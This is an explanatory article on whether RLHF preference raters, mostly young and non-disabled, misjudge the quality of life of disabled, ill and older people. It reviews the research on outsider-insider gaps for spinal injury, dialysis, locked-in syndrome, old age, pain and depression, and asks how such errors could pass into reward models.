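# Preference raters' mistakes about other people's quality of life, and their effect on reward models

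## What raters are asked to judge, and how their answers become a reward

Companies train AI chat systems partly on the judgments of raters, people paid to read two or more answers to the same request and say which is better. The system then learns to produce answers like the ones raters chose. Many requests concern the life of the person asking, which may be unlike the rater's. Research has often found that outsiders rate the lives of disabled, ill and old people lower than those people do themselves. If raters share that tendency, and if it is an error, training could carry it into the advice these people later receive.

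In an invented example, a 34-year-old woman writes that an accident two months ago left her paralysed from the waist down. A surgeon has offered an operation that might restore some movement but might also kill her, and she asks whether to take the risk. One answer gives the odds and favours surgery, arguing that even a small chance of walking again is worth considerable danger. The other gives the same odds but favours waiting, adding that many people with her injury come to describe their lives as good and that she could talk to some of them before deciding. Both answers are polite, clear and correct about the surgery. To choose between them, a rater needs some idea of how her life will go if she never walks again, because that is the life she would be risking death to escape.

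### From a choice to a score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps: collecting feedback from people, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and tuning the AI system to score well on that model. OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT systems, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives a full example.

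OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. In each task, a rater ranked between four and nine model-written responses to one prompt. A ranking breaks down into pairs (four responses make six pairs, nine make 36), and each pair gives one preference label, which records which response the rater preferred. With labels on about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, the chat system wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training shifted the system towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. No person rated anything in that step, so the paralysed woman could get an answer shaped by raters who never saw a question like hers. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some newer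 methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the preference labels.

Turning labels into scores takes a formula, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives it in a form equivalent to this one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees the prompt *x* prefers response *y*₁ to response *y*₂. The reward model gives these responses the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The term with *e* is always positive and shrinks towards zero as *r*₁ − *r*₂ grows, so the fraction approaches 1.

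The predicted probability that a rater will choose one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a total penalty, summed over all the labels. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of one point, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the rater chose the other.

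The formula has no term for who the rater was or why they chose an answer. A label in favour of the surgery answer is the same whether the rater dreaded the thought of a wheelchair or disliked the other answer's layout. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common assumption that each pair of answers has one fixed probability that raters will prefer the first to the second, so that disagreement between raters is noise and enough labels will average it out. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so there is a lot of disagreement to average out, but averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater.

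Developers may also filter the labels before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, with three to five ratings for each pair of responses, on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, averaged them, and threw out pairs on which even those three were far apart. This is a sensible guard against careless work, but it would also remove the rating of a lone rater who had lived with paralysis and disagreed sharply with four who had not.

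Many labels now come from AI judges, language models that rate outputs in place of a person. Coyne calls this a major new trend and says it is much cheaper than human feedback. Of the nine general-purpose preference datasets that Wang and colleagues compare, two took their labels from OpenAI's GPT-4, and two more combine human and model labels. Some projects split the work between models and people. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, a model scores answers to open-ended questions against a rubric written by people with legal knowledge, and a person then checks each preference. AI judges have not lived with paralysis either, and Coyne says their verdicts draw on the text they were first trained on, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or some of each.

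Ordinary users also supply labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these choices presumably help train later reward models. The paralysed woman may therefore be a rater herself.

### Four things a preference can report

Suppose a paid rater picks the answer that leans towards surgery. The label could be a report of any of these:

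- which text reads better, as a piece of writing or advice;
- what the rater would want to do in the woman's place;
- how the rater would feel after some years of paralysis;
- how the woman herself, or people with her injury, do feel.

The rater is the best available source on the first two judgments, since they concern the rater's own tastes and wishes. The last two are predictions about experience, and they can be false. Psychologists call predicting how an event or condition will feel, for oneself or for someone else, affective forecasting. A rater can be right about himself and wrong about another person. A keen mountaineer might be right that paralysis would make him miserable for years, but wrong to suppose the same of a woman who spends her days writing software. The answer to her question depends on how she will feel, but the rater gives only one label, which could reflect any of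 the four judgments.

An insider belongs to the group or lives with the condition that a rater has to judge, and an outsider does not. Studies often use the terms in-group and out-group. Whether a rater is an insider depends on the question, so a deaf rater is an insider on deafness but an outsider on paralysis. The woman in the example has been an insider for only two months, and she too has to predict what the next twenty years will be like.

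### What the instructions ask for

Published instructions to raters rarely specify which of the four is wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, an OpenAI paper, includes instructions for its final evaluations that use two different questions. When two responses are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters should ask which is "more likely to cause harm to an end user", meaning the people whom the task affects most in the real world. That is close to asking about the woman's life. For borderline cases, the guiding question is "which output would you rather receive" from an assistant, which asks about the rater. OpenAI had earlier asked raters to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. It also acknowledged that its raters had not written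 the prompts and might misread what the users wanted.

Wang and colleagues publish much longer guidelines. Raters score each response on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and base their final preference mainly on helpfulness. The most helpful response is one "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". None of the scales covers what happens to the person who follows the advice. Raters must also flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would never label the question about the operation. OpenAI's rules instead kept medical advice and therapy in the task as "high stakes" areas, in which raters should put truth and safety before helpfulness.

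A medical filter reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone may ask how to plan a holiday with a husband who has dementia, or whether a daughter who uses a wheelchair should go to a university far from home. Neither is plainly a request for medical advice, and a good answer to either depends on an idea of what that person's life is like. Users also send the finished system the kinds of prompts that raters skipped, and its reward model learned to score answers from examples on other subjects.

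Coyne attributes the vagueness to uncertainty about what raters are for. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, give evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide as a sample of the public. Coyne finds the first idea in OpenAI's paper, which describes aligning the system to the researchers' preferences, and the second in an early Anthropic paper, which let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. DeepMind's raters checked responses against specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. When instructions do not say which role applies, Coyne expects the labels to mix attempts at different tasks. This matters for the woman's question because, if raters are there to give evidence about how a life goes, Coyne's argument supports choosing people in a position to know. He cites the view in philosophy that outsiders often cannot anticipate how a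 decision will harm those it affects.

Little is known about how much the wording of instructions changes raters' labels. In 2023 Casper and colleagues found no public research on the effect of different instructions. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people read the same question differently and often make up a preference on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This shows that verdicts about harm can depend heavily on whose answers the developer keeps, although the result does not isolate judgements about other people's lives.

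### Who the raters are

Most published work does not say how old its raters are, and disability gets even less attention. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit what 1,603 papers on language technology report about the people who labelled or judged their data. Papers reported these people's ages for 7.3 per cent of tasks from 2022 to 2025, up from 0.8 per cent in the previous four years. The audit's 26 categories of information include political orientation but not disability.

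The best-known figures on raters date from 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT survey drew 19 replies, about three quarters of them from people under 35 and none from anyone aged 65 or over, and its published results include no question on disability. In *LaMDA* (2022), on a Google dialogue system, about 12 per cent of the people who produced conversations reported a disability or medical condition, and none was 65 or over. The American pool that labelled responses for safety was somewhat older, with about 4 per cent aged 65 or over. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) surveyed 115 of the 324 people it had paid to provoke bad behaviour from its models. Of those surveyed, 92 per cent reported no disability and four people had difficulty moving about. Even a pool with a fair share of disabled people can therefore include very few people with any one condition.

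Newer figures are scattered and come from research projects:

- In *STAR* (2024), a study of attacks on language models, 45.7 per cent of the American participants stated that they had no disability, and 12.5 per cent reported one affecting vision. Only 1.0 per cent were 65 or over. Age was unknown for a tenth of them, so gaps in the data may also account for part of the disability figure.
- *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, had raters of whom 89 per cent were between 18 and 40.
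- In *"Label from Somewhere"* (2026), a small study of labelling for AI alignment, 9 of 30 participants were disabled, and the average age was 34.
- *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people per scenario to pick the preferable action and breaks its data down by nationality, age and gender, but not by disability.

Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters but published only their countries. No company appears to have released a breakdown by age or disability of the raters behind today's leading commercial systems. The available figures suggest that few people in these pools are over 65. The reported share of disabled raters ranges from under a tenth to nearly a third, so the figures do not support a general statement about them.

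Deliberately recruiting raters with lived experience of what they judge is possible but uncommon. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) recommended including members of the groups that a model will affect. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, and instead asked applicants which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) split its 104 annotators equally between people with and without lived experience, though its subjects were immigration, religion, and gender and sexuality. By contrast, the 27 annotators in *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), a study of how people and language models perceive dementia, were between 22 and 36, and none had cared for anyone with the condition.

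### Three links

A young pool of raters with vague instructions is evidence of harm only if three things are also true. First, outsiders must be mistaken about the lives in question, and not just rate them differently than insiders do. Second, the mistake must affect their labels. It may not, since a rater with a bleak view of paralysis can still choose between two answers on accuracy or tone. Third, the reward model must learn the mistake and give higher scores to answers that take the bleak view. It might instead learn from the same labels only that raters like clear and accurate text.

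## How far outsiders' ratings differ from those of disabled, ill and older people

In 1978, Sackett and Torrance studied ratings of life on dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, patients rated their own quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed that a patient's would be 0.39 (reported in Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005, *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*).

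Most later comparisons also show that outsiders expect a worse life than insiders report. The size of the gap depends on the condition and on the question asked. It tends to be widest when healthy people imagine having a condition and insiders report on their own lives. When both groups rate the same written description of an illness, the gap is small, and some researchers find none. For a few conditions, insiders may report a worse life than outsiders expect.

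### Disability

The gap is usually called the disability paradox. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) asked why many people with serious and lasting disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life when most observers think their daily lives undesirable. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

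That result is less dramatic than its name suggests. Almost half of the interviewees did not rate their lives so highly, and all of them were disabled, so there is no matching figure for outsiders. Those who called their lives good and those who called them poor gave similar accounts of what mattered to them: a balance between body, mind and spirit, and good relations with the people around them.

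In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart and colleagues (1994) asked emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three major trauma centres to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. They compared the answers with earlier ratings from 128 people with high-level injuries, which paralyse more of the body than lower ones. Only 18 per cent of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 per cent of the injured people were glad. Only 17 per cent of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86 per cent of the injured people reported one.

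Gaps of about 70 percentage points could remain large even if the samples were considerably biased. Of the 233 staff, 80 did not complete the survey, but even if all 80 had expected to be glad to be alive, the staff figure would rise only to 46 per cent. Bias in the injured group is harder to assess, because the group contains only people who survived and were willing to answer questions about their lives.

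Some 41 per cent of the staff also thought that efforts to resuscitate people with severe injuries were too aggressive. If they had such an injury themselves, 22 per cent would want nothing done to keep them alive and another 23 per cent would want only pain relief. In a later discussion of the survey, Gerhart and Corbet add that just 22 per cent would want every measure needed to keep them alive. These staff treat spinal injuries for a living, so professional contact with a condition doesn't guarantee a view close to that of the people who have it. However, emergency staff see patients in the first hours, when they are at their worst, and may rarely meet them again.

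Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. People with it are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, and in its classic form they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to answer a questionnaire. Respondents rated their well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period they had ever known, to +5, the best period of their life before the syndrome.

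The researchers could analyse 65 replies, from people who had lived with locked-in syndrome for a median of eight years. Of these, 47 people (72 per cent) gave a rating of zero or higher, which the researchers counted as happy. Their median rating was +3, and the median for the other 18 was −4. People were more often happy if they had been locked in for longer, had recovered some speech or had no anxiety. The link with time may arise because people adapt or, as the researchers note, because unhappy people die sooner and drop out of the comparison.

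The 72 per cent is uncertain because many of the people invited are not counted in it. Seventy-seven never replied, and the researchers excluded another 26 because of missing answers. The 47 happy people make up 28 per cent of those invited, so the true share could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone missing was unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think that most of the likely biases push the result upwards. The people they excluded had more pain and less education than those they included. Membership of an association suggests a stable condition and some social life, and everyone needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have discouraged complaints.

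No outsiders used the same scale, but *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues* reports the views of 3,332 people at conferences, about half of them clinicians. Three quarters of the respondents opposed withdrawing treatment from people with locked-in syndrome, yet 56 per cent would not want to be kept alive if they had it themselves. Their answers thus depended heavily on whether they were thinking of a patient or of themselves, which instructions to AI raters often don't specify.

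Whether the patients disagree with these outsiders depends on the question. Only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia (7 per cent) wanted it. But 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, which is close to the outsiders' 56 per cent, and even in the happy group only half wanted to be resuscitated. Apparently a person can call life good and still not want doctors to prolong it by every possible means. A rater who learned only that most of these patients are happy might still misjudge what they want.

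The largest recent survey of doctors asked about disability in general. For *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021) sent questionnaires to a random sample of American doctors in seven specialties and received 714 usable replies, a response rate of 61.0 per cent. When asked whether people with significant disability have a better, equal or worse overall quality of life than people without disability, 82.4 per cent of the doctors chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". The published figure combines these two answers, although they express very different beliefs. More than a third of the doctors said that they or a family member had a significant disability, so many were not complete outsiders.

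The doctors' belief that disabled people have a worse quality of life may be partly correct. *Self-rated health and quality of life in adults attending regional disability services* covers interviews with 427 users of Irish disability centres. The 180 people with physical or sensory disabilities rated their quality of life lower than the general public rated its own, while the 247 people with intellectual disabilities rated theirs higher. Iezzoni and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might have answered differently about particular types of disability. They also had no ratings from disabled people to compare with the doctors' answers, so the 82.4 per cent measures how common the belief is but not how far it is from the truth.

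### Moods on dialysis

Patients may overstate their happiness when a researcher asks them to rate their lives overall, so Riis and colleagues sampled people's moods throughout the day. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, the device beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute period (two hours for the first few pairs), and the person recorded their mood just before the beep on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered an average of 39 times and healthy people 43 times.

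The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy participants' was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. At the end of the week, the healthy participants read a description of a dialysis patient's life, imagined living it, and estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood. Their estimates averaged −0.38, which means they expected to feel slightly bad overall, whereas the patients felt fairly good. They had rated their own typical week at 0.67, so they expected dialysis to lower their mood by about one point, compared with the measured difference of 0.13 between the groups.

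| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured mood over the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood they remembered from the same week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood they predicted for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood patients predicted if they had never been ill | 1.16 | not asked |

The patients remembered their own week accurately, but they overestimated how good they would have felt if they had never had kidney disease. They thought they would have averaged 1.16, well above what healthy people actually felt. The paralysed woman deciding on surgery has to make both kinds of judgement, because she is comparing the life she is living with the one she has missed.

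How far the result extends to other dialysis patients depends on who took part. The nine dialysis centres had 299 patients. The researchers excluded 45, including people who were blind, deaf or had dementia, and 90 of the rest agreed to join. After some dropped out, answered too few beeps or could not be matched with a healthy person, 49 remained. To check for bias, the researchers gave a short questionnaire to many of the patients who had declined, whose average mood was 0.74. Twenty patients who had answered enough beeps but had no healthy match averaged 0.69. Both averages are close to the main result.

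Riis and colleagues also point out that mood is only one part of a good life, and healthy people may fear illness because of what it would do to their achievements or their sense of who they are. Every patient had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the study doesn't cover the first weeks of treatment. Their dialysis took about three hours three times a week and left them able to work, exercise and go out. Because they reported hardly more pain than the healthy group, the study is a poor guide to painful illness, though it is strong evidence about illness that is burdensome but manageable.

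### When both groups value the same illness

Health economists have collected far more comparisons than psychologists, using health-state values. A health-state value is a number for the quality of life in a condition, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. There are three common ways to obtain one:

- In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition. Someone who finds eight healthy years as good as ten years with it gives it a value of 0.8.
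- In a standard gamble, people say how large a risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health.
- On a visual analogue scale, people mark a point on a line between the best and worst health.

Two attempts to pool these comparisons reached different conclusions. In *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. They separated studies in which patients valued their own condition from studies in which patients and the public both valued a hypothetical one. The average difference was no more than 0.01 in either set, and they concluded that either patients' or the public's values could guide the use of scarce health funds.

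Four years later, Peeters and Stiggelbout did find a difference in an analysis of 40 estimates from 30 studies, which also appears in Peeters's thesis *Mind the gap* (2011). Patients gave values 0.20 standard deviations higher than other people did, which is conventionally a small effect (the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread). The gap on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.05 for time trade-offs and 0.04 for visual analogue scales, while standard gambles showed no reliable gap. A difference of 0.05 means that the public would give up about six months more out of ten years than patients would to be rid of the illness.

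Peeters and Stiggelbout offer two explanations for the disagreement, neither of them conclusive. Ten of their studies were new, and Dolders and colleagues had treated several results from the same study as independent, which can distort the average and its margin of error. Both teams still found a much smaller average gap than Gerhart and colleagues found among emergency staff.

Part of the reason is what people were asked to value. Peeters and Stiggelbout found a gap of 0.67 standard deviations when patients valued their own health, but only 0.14 when patients and others valued the same written description. In time trade-offs alone, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale. These results are suggestive at best, because the 0.67 comes from only six estimates and the 0.24 from only three, and the contrasts lose statistical significance after a strict correction for the number of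 tests. They are consistent with the dialysis study, in which patients were living on dialysis and healthy people had only read about it.

Peeters and Stiggelbout also left out every study in which outsiders tried to guess how a patient would answer, which is the skill AI raters need. In the studies they kept, outsiders rated how bad they themselves would find a condition. A healthy person might dread an illness and still predict correctly that most people who have it are content, so the averages don't measure how well outsiders predict patients' answers. The analysis also excluded mental illness, so it doesn't cover depression.

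Newer studies still disagree about whether the public gives lower or higher values than people who have had the illness. In *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025), 70 members of the public and 72 thyroid cancer survivors valued ten descriptions of a small, slow-growing tumour and its treatments. The public gave lower values to all ten. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the average gap was 0.044, or about five months in ten years. The researchers had planned for 94 people in each group but stopped early once the difference was significant, a practice that tends to exaggerate effects. They also cite a study in which the public gave higher values than people with breast or colorectal cancer to the same general descriptions of ill health, and the gap widened as the descriptions got worse.

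### Old age

Unlike most disabilities, old age is something outsiders expect to experience. Lacey, Smith and Ubel (2006), in *Hope I Die Before I Get Old*, surveyed just over 540 adults online, about half of them aged 21 to 40 and half over 60. Participants rated their own current happiness and estimated how happy most people are at 30 and at 70. Both age groups thought the average person is happier at 30 than at 70, but the older participants rated their own happiness higher than the younger participants rated theirs.

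Older people in this survey shared the outsiders' low opinion of old age, but their reports about their own lives contradicted it. An older rater who is asked what old people's lives are like may therefore repeat the same stereotype as a young one, and asking about the rater's own life may be more informative. Older people who answered online surveys in 2006 were probably healthier and better off than their peers, so their reports may not be typical. The survey also compared two generations at a single time, so it can't show how anyone's happiness changes with age.

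*Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-Shape in Wellbeing* (Schwandt, 2016) used a German household survey that interviews the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating five years ahead. Schwandt matched 132,609 predictions with the ratings people later gave. People aged 21 overestimated their future satisfaction by 9.8 per cent, while those aged 68 underestimated theirs by 4.5 per cent, which is about 0.3 points for someone whose later rating was 7.

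This error is much smaller than the one in the dialysis study, and it concerns older people's predictions about their own next few years, not young people's predictions about old age. Older people expected those years to go worse than they turned out. The figures may somewhat exaggerate this pessimism, because they include only people who were still answering the survey five years later. Some of those who had died or become too ill to take part may have been right to expect a decline.

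The age pattern has changed since these studies. Economists long described happiness as U-shaped over life, with a low point around 50, and Blanchflower (2021) reported that shape in data from 145 countries in *Is Happiness U-Shaped Everywhere?* In *The Declining Mental Health of the Young and the Global Disappearance of the Unhappiness Hump Shape in Age*, Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu (2025) analysed large American and British surveys and an online survey covering 44 countries, and found that unhappiness no longer peaks in middle age. It is now highest among the young and falls with age, mainly because young people's mental health has worsened.

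A rater in his twenties who assumes that people in their seventies are unhappier than his own generation is therefore further from the averages than a rater who assumed the same twenty years ago. However, the averages come from household surveys, which miss most people in nursing homes, and these residents are among the older people who depend most on others' judgements about their lives.

### Where outsiders' gloom is partly right

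The dialysis researchers had no record of the patients' moods before their illness. Long-running household surveys do include ratings from before and after the start of a disability, and their results are less encouraging about adaptation, the change in feelings, skills and goals that follows a lasting change in circumstances.

Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and a British sample of 272 people for a shorter period. Well-being fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also used British data but found more recovery. They estimated, in calculations they described as illustrative,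 that people regained about 30 per cent of the loss after a severe disability and about 50 per cent after a milder one. In both analyses, a substantial part of the loss remained.

These results conflict with the dialysis study less than they seem to. Riis and colleagues calculated that their sample could reliably detect a mood difference of 0.23 points, which is nearly half a standard deviation of the patients' moods, judging by the margins of error they report. Their study could therefore have missed a lasting loss at the lower end of Lucas's range. The healthy participants expected dialysis to lower their mood by about two standard deviations, more than the largest loss Lucas found. The comparison is rough, since mood and well-being over a whole year are different measures and kidney failure is only one kind of disability. Still, it shows how a disability can do lasting harm that outsiders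 still overestimate.

Money, work and medical care also affect the quality of life of people with disabilities. Mugisa, Kironde and Mwaka (2023), in *Quality of life of patients with traumatic spinal cord injuries*, studied 103 patients at a hospital in Uganda, on average 20.5 months after their injuries. Overall quality of life was poor for 87.4 per cent of them, whereas 86 per cent of survivors in the study by Gerhart and colleagues had an average or better quality of life. Nearly three quarters of the Ugandan patients were unemployed, 62.1 per cent had no steady income and 84.5 per cent had medical complications. Their quality of life was also lower because they came from a hospital's spine unit and many had been injured recently. A rater who had learned from European and American research that people with spinal injuries are mostly satisfied would have badly misjudged this group.

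Chronic pain is another exception. In *Which factors have an association to the Quality of Life*, a survey of 1,479 Germans with spinal cord injuries, pain and poor sleep were among the problems most closely associated with a lower quality of life. Yet outsiders often underestimate pain. In most of the 80 studies reviewed in *Professionals Underestimate Patients' Pain* (Seers, Derry and colleagues, 2018), health professionals rated patients' pain lower than the patients did. These studies measured how strong the pain was, and few comparisons show whether outsiders also overrate the lives of people in daily pain. If they do, the usual gap would be reversed. The same rater could underestimate both the quality of life in a wheelchair and the pain that sometimes comes with a spinal injury.

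### Depression

Outsiders may also underestimate how bad depression is, though the evidence is less direct than for paralysis or dialysis. *Experience-based health state valuation using the EQ VAS* uses Swedish register data on 172,070 patients in nine groups, who described their health problems and rated their overall health. In most of the groups, and in the general population, anxiety or depression lowered the overall rating more than any other kind of problem in the questionnaire, including pain and trouble with walking.

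People who only imagine health problems appear to rank them differently from people who have them. Dolan and Metcalfe (2012), in *Valuing Health*, compared the public's choices between hypothetical conditions with the well-being of people who had those conditions. Relative to physical problems such as trouble with walking, anxiety and depression reduced well-being more than the hypothetical choices implied. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* likewise notes that the gap between valuations of imagined and experienced conditions differs in size and even direction between aspects of health, for example between mental and physical health.

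Direct comparisons are harder to interpret. *Time trade-off health state utility values for depression*, a review of 14 studies, found that health-state values for written descriptions of depression ranged from 0.96, given by health professionals, to 0.31, given by patients valuing severe depression. Because the descriptions differed in severity, the gap between these extremes is only weak evidence that outsiders take depression too lightly. When people with depression valued their own condition, the results ranged from 0.89 to 0.24, which is too wide a range for any single figure to represent how bad the condition is.

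People with and without depression may also differ in how much weight they give to its severity. *Do individuals with and without depression value depression differently?* reports that people without depression put the mildest and most severe descriptions only 0.15 apart, and people with depression 0.13 apart. In an earlier study it cites, the distance ranged from about 5 points on a 100-point scale among severely depressed people to about 12.5 points among people with no depression. Outsiders' values could therefore look too high or too low depending on how severe a depression the researchers describe.

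If outsiders underestimate quality of life with paralysis and overestimate it with depression, no single correction will suit both. Raters told to assume that ill and disabled people are happier than they seem might judge answers to a question about wheelchairs more accurately, but answers to someone with severe depression less accurately.

### The gaps compared

In the table, "lower" means that outsiders expected or assigned a worse life than insiders reported.

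| Condition | Outsiders compared with insiders | Size of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe spinal cord injury | Much lower | 18% of emergency staff expected to be glad to be alive; 92% of injured people were | Gerhart and colleagues |
| Spinal cord injury in Uganda | No outsiders asked | 87.4% of patients had a poor quality of life | Mugisa and colleagues |
| Locked-in syndrome | Unclear, as the questions differed | 56% of outsiders would not want to be kept alive; 58% of patients did not want resuscitation, but 7% wanted euthanasia | *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues*; Bruno and colleagues |
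| Disability in general | Probably lower | 82.4% of doctors expected a worse quality of life than non-disabled people have; 54.3% of disabled interviewees called theirs good or excellent | Iezzoni and colleagues; Albrecht and Devlieger |
| Kidney dialysis | Much lower | Predicted mood −0.38, measured mood 0.70, on a scale from −2 to 2 | Riis and colleagues |
| Physical illnesses, pooled | Slightly lower, or no difference | 0.20 standard deviations in one analysis; no more than 0.01 on the value scale in the other | Peeters and Stiggelbout; Dolders and colleagues |
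| Low-risk thyroid cancer | Slightly lower | 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1 | *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* |
| Old age | Lower | Young and old both thought people happier at 30 than at 70; the older group reported more happiness than the younger | Lacey, Smith and Ubel |
| Own satisfaction five years ahead, at age 68 | Lower, though these are insiders' own predictions | 4.5% below the later rating | Schwandt |
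| Pain | Outsiders underestimate its strength | Found in most of 80 studies; effect on ratings of whole lives unclear | Seers and colleagues |
| Depression | Possibly higher | No agreed figure | Dolan and Metcalfe |

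## Why the ratings differ, and who is mistaken

A gap between outsiders' and insiders' ratings doesn't show whose ratings are wrong. Outsiders may predict badly, or insiders may use the scale differently, remember selectively or make the best of a bad situation. The two groups may also be answering different questions.

Someone rating a life might be answering a factual question about how it feels to the person living it, or an evaluative question about how good it is and what is worth giving up to change it. Suppose the paralysed woman is in a good mood for most of each day five years after her accident. Anyone who predicted lasting misery was wrong about the facts. She might still think that walking again is worth some risk of death, and her good moods would not make that a mistake.

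### How outsiders go wrong

People overrate the effect of one feature of a life when they focus on it. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) named this the focusing illusion in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, for which they surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in southern California. Some students rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5. Others estimated the satisfaction of a student with the same values and interests at another of the universities.

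Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, with an adjusted difference of 0.01 points. Yet Midwesterners expected a Californian to be 0.57 points more satisfied than another Midwesterner, and Californians expected a difference of 0.64. The students were right that Californians like their weather more (by about four points, for winter weather), but they mistakenly thought that weather matters a great deal to how satisfied people are with life as a whole.

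Schkade and Kahneman think the same thing happens when people imagine paralysis. Once the condition is no longer new, a paralysed person spends much of the day thinking about other things, such as food or gossip, while someone imagining that life thinks mainly about the paralysis. They asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs) are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia guessed 32 per cent good and 43 per cent bad. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53 per cent good and 20 per cent bad. The survey can't show that attention caused the difference, because the students who knew someone also had more information. The researchers also didn't have measurements of paraplegic people's moods to compare with the guesses.

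Outsiders also underestimate adaptation. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of arguments about whose health-state values are most accurate, describes several forms of it, drawing on a list by the philosopher Paul Menzel and colleagues. People may take up new activities, such as wheelchair aerobics for a cyclist who becomes paraplegic. They also become more skilled at using the abilities they still have, and some come to care about different things. Outsiders miss these changes when they imagine waking up paralysed tomorrow with the skills and ambitions they have today.

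If people neglect adaptation, their predictions should get worse the further ahead they look. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern among 643 students awaiting an exam grade and 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. Participants overestimated how much the event would affect their mood, and the error grew as time passed. Grades and elections are minor compared with paralysis, but studies of illness point the same way. *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review by the Happier Lives Institute, describes a study by Walsh and Ayton in which healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9 and people with a chronic illness rated theirs at 5.9. The healthy group had expected the ill group to average 3.9.

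The same review, which argues that mental illness deserves more attention from donors, describes a study by Greene and colleagues in which participants expected people to adapt more to depression than to paraplegia. The evidence suggests that people adapt more to paraplegia. Someone with paraplegia can forget about it for an hour, but depression affects mood directly and is hard to ignore. This would help explain why outsiders seem to overestimate the harm of paralysis but may underestimate the harm of depression.

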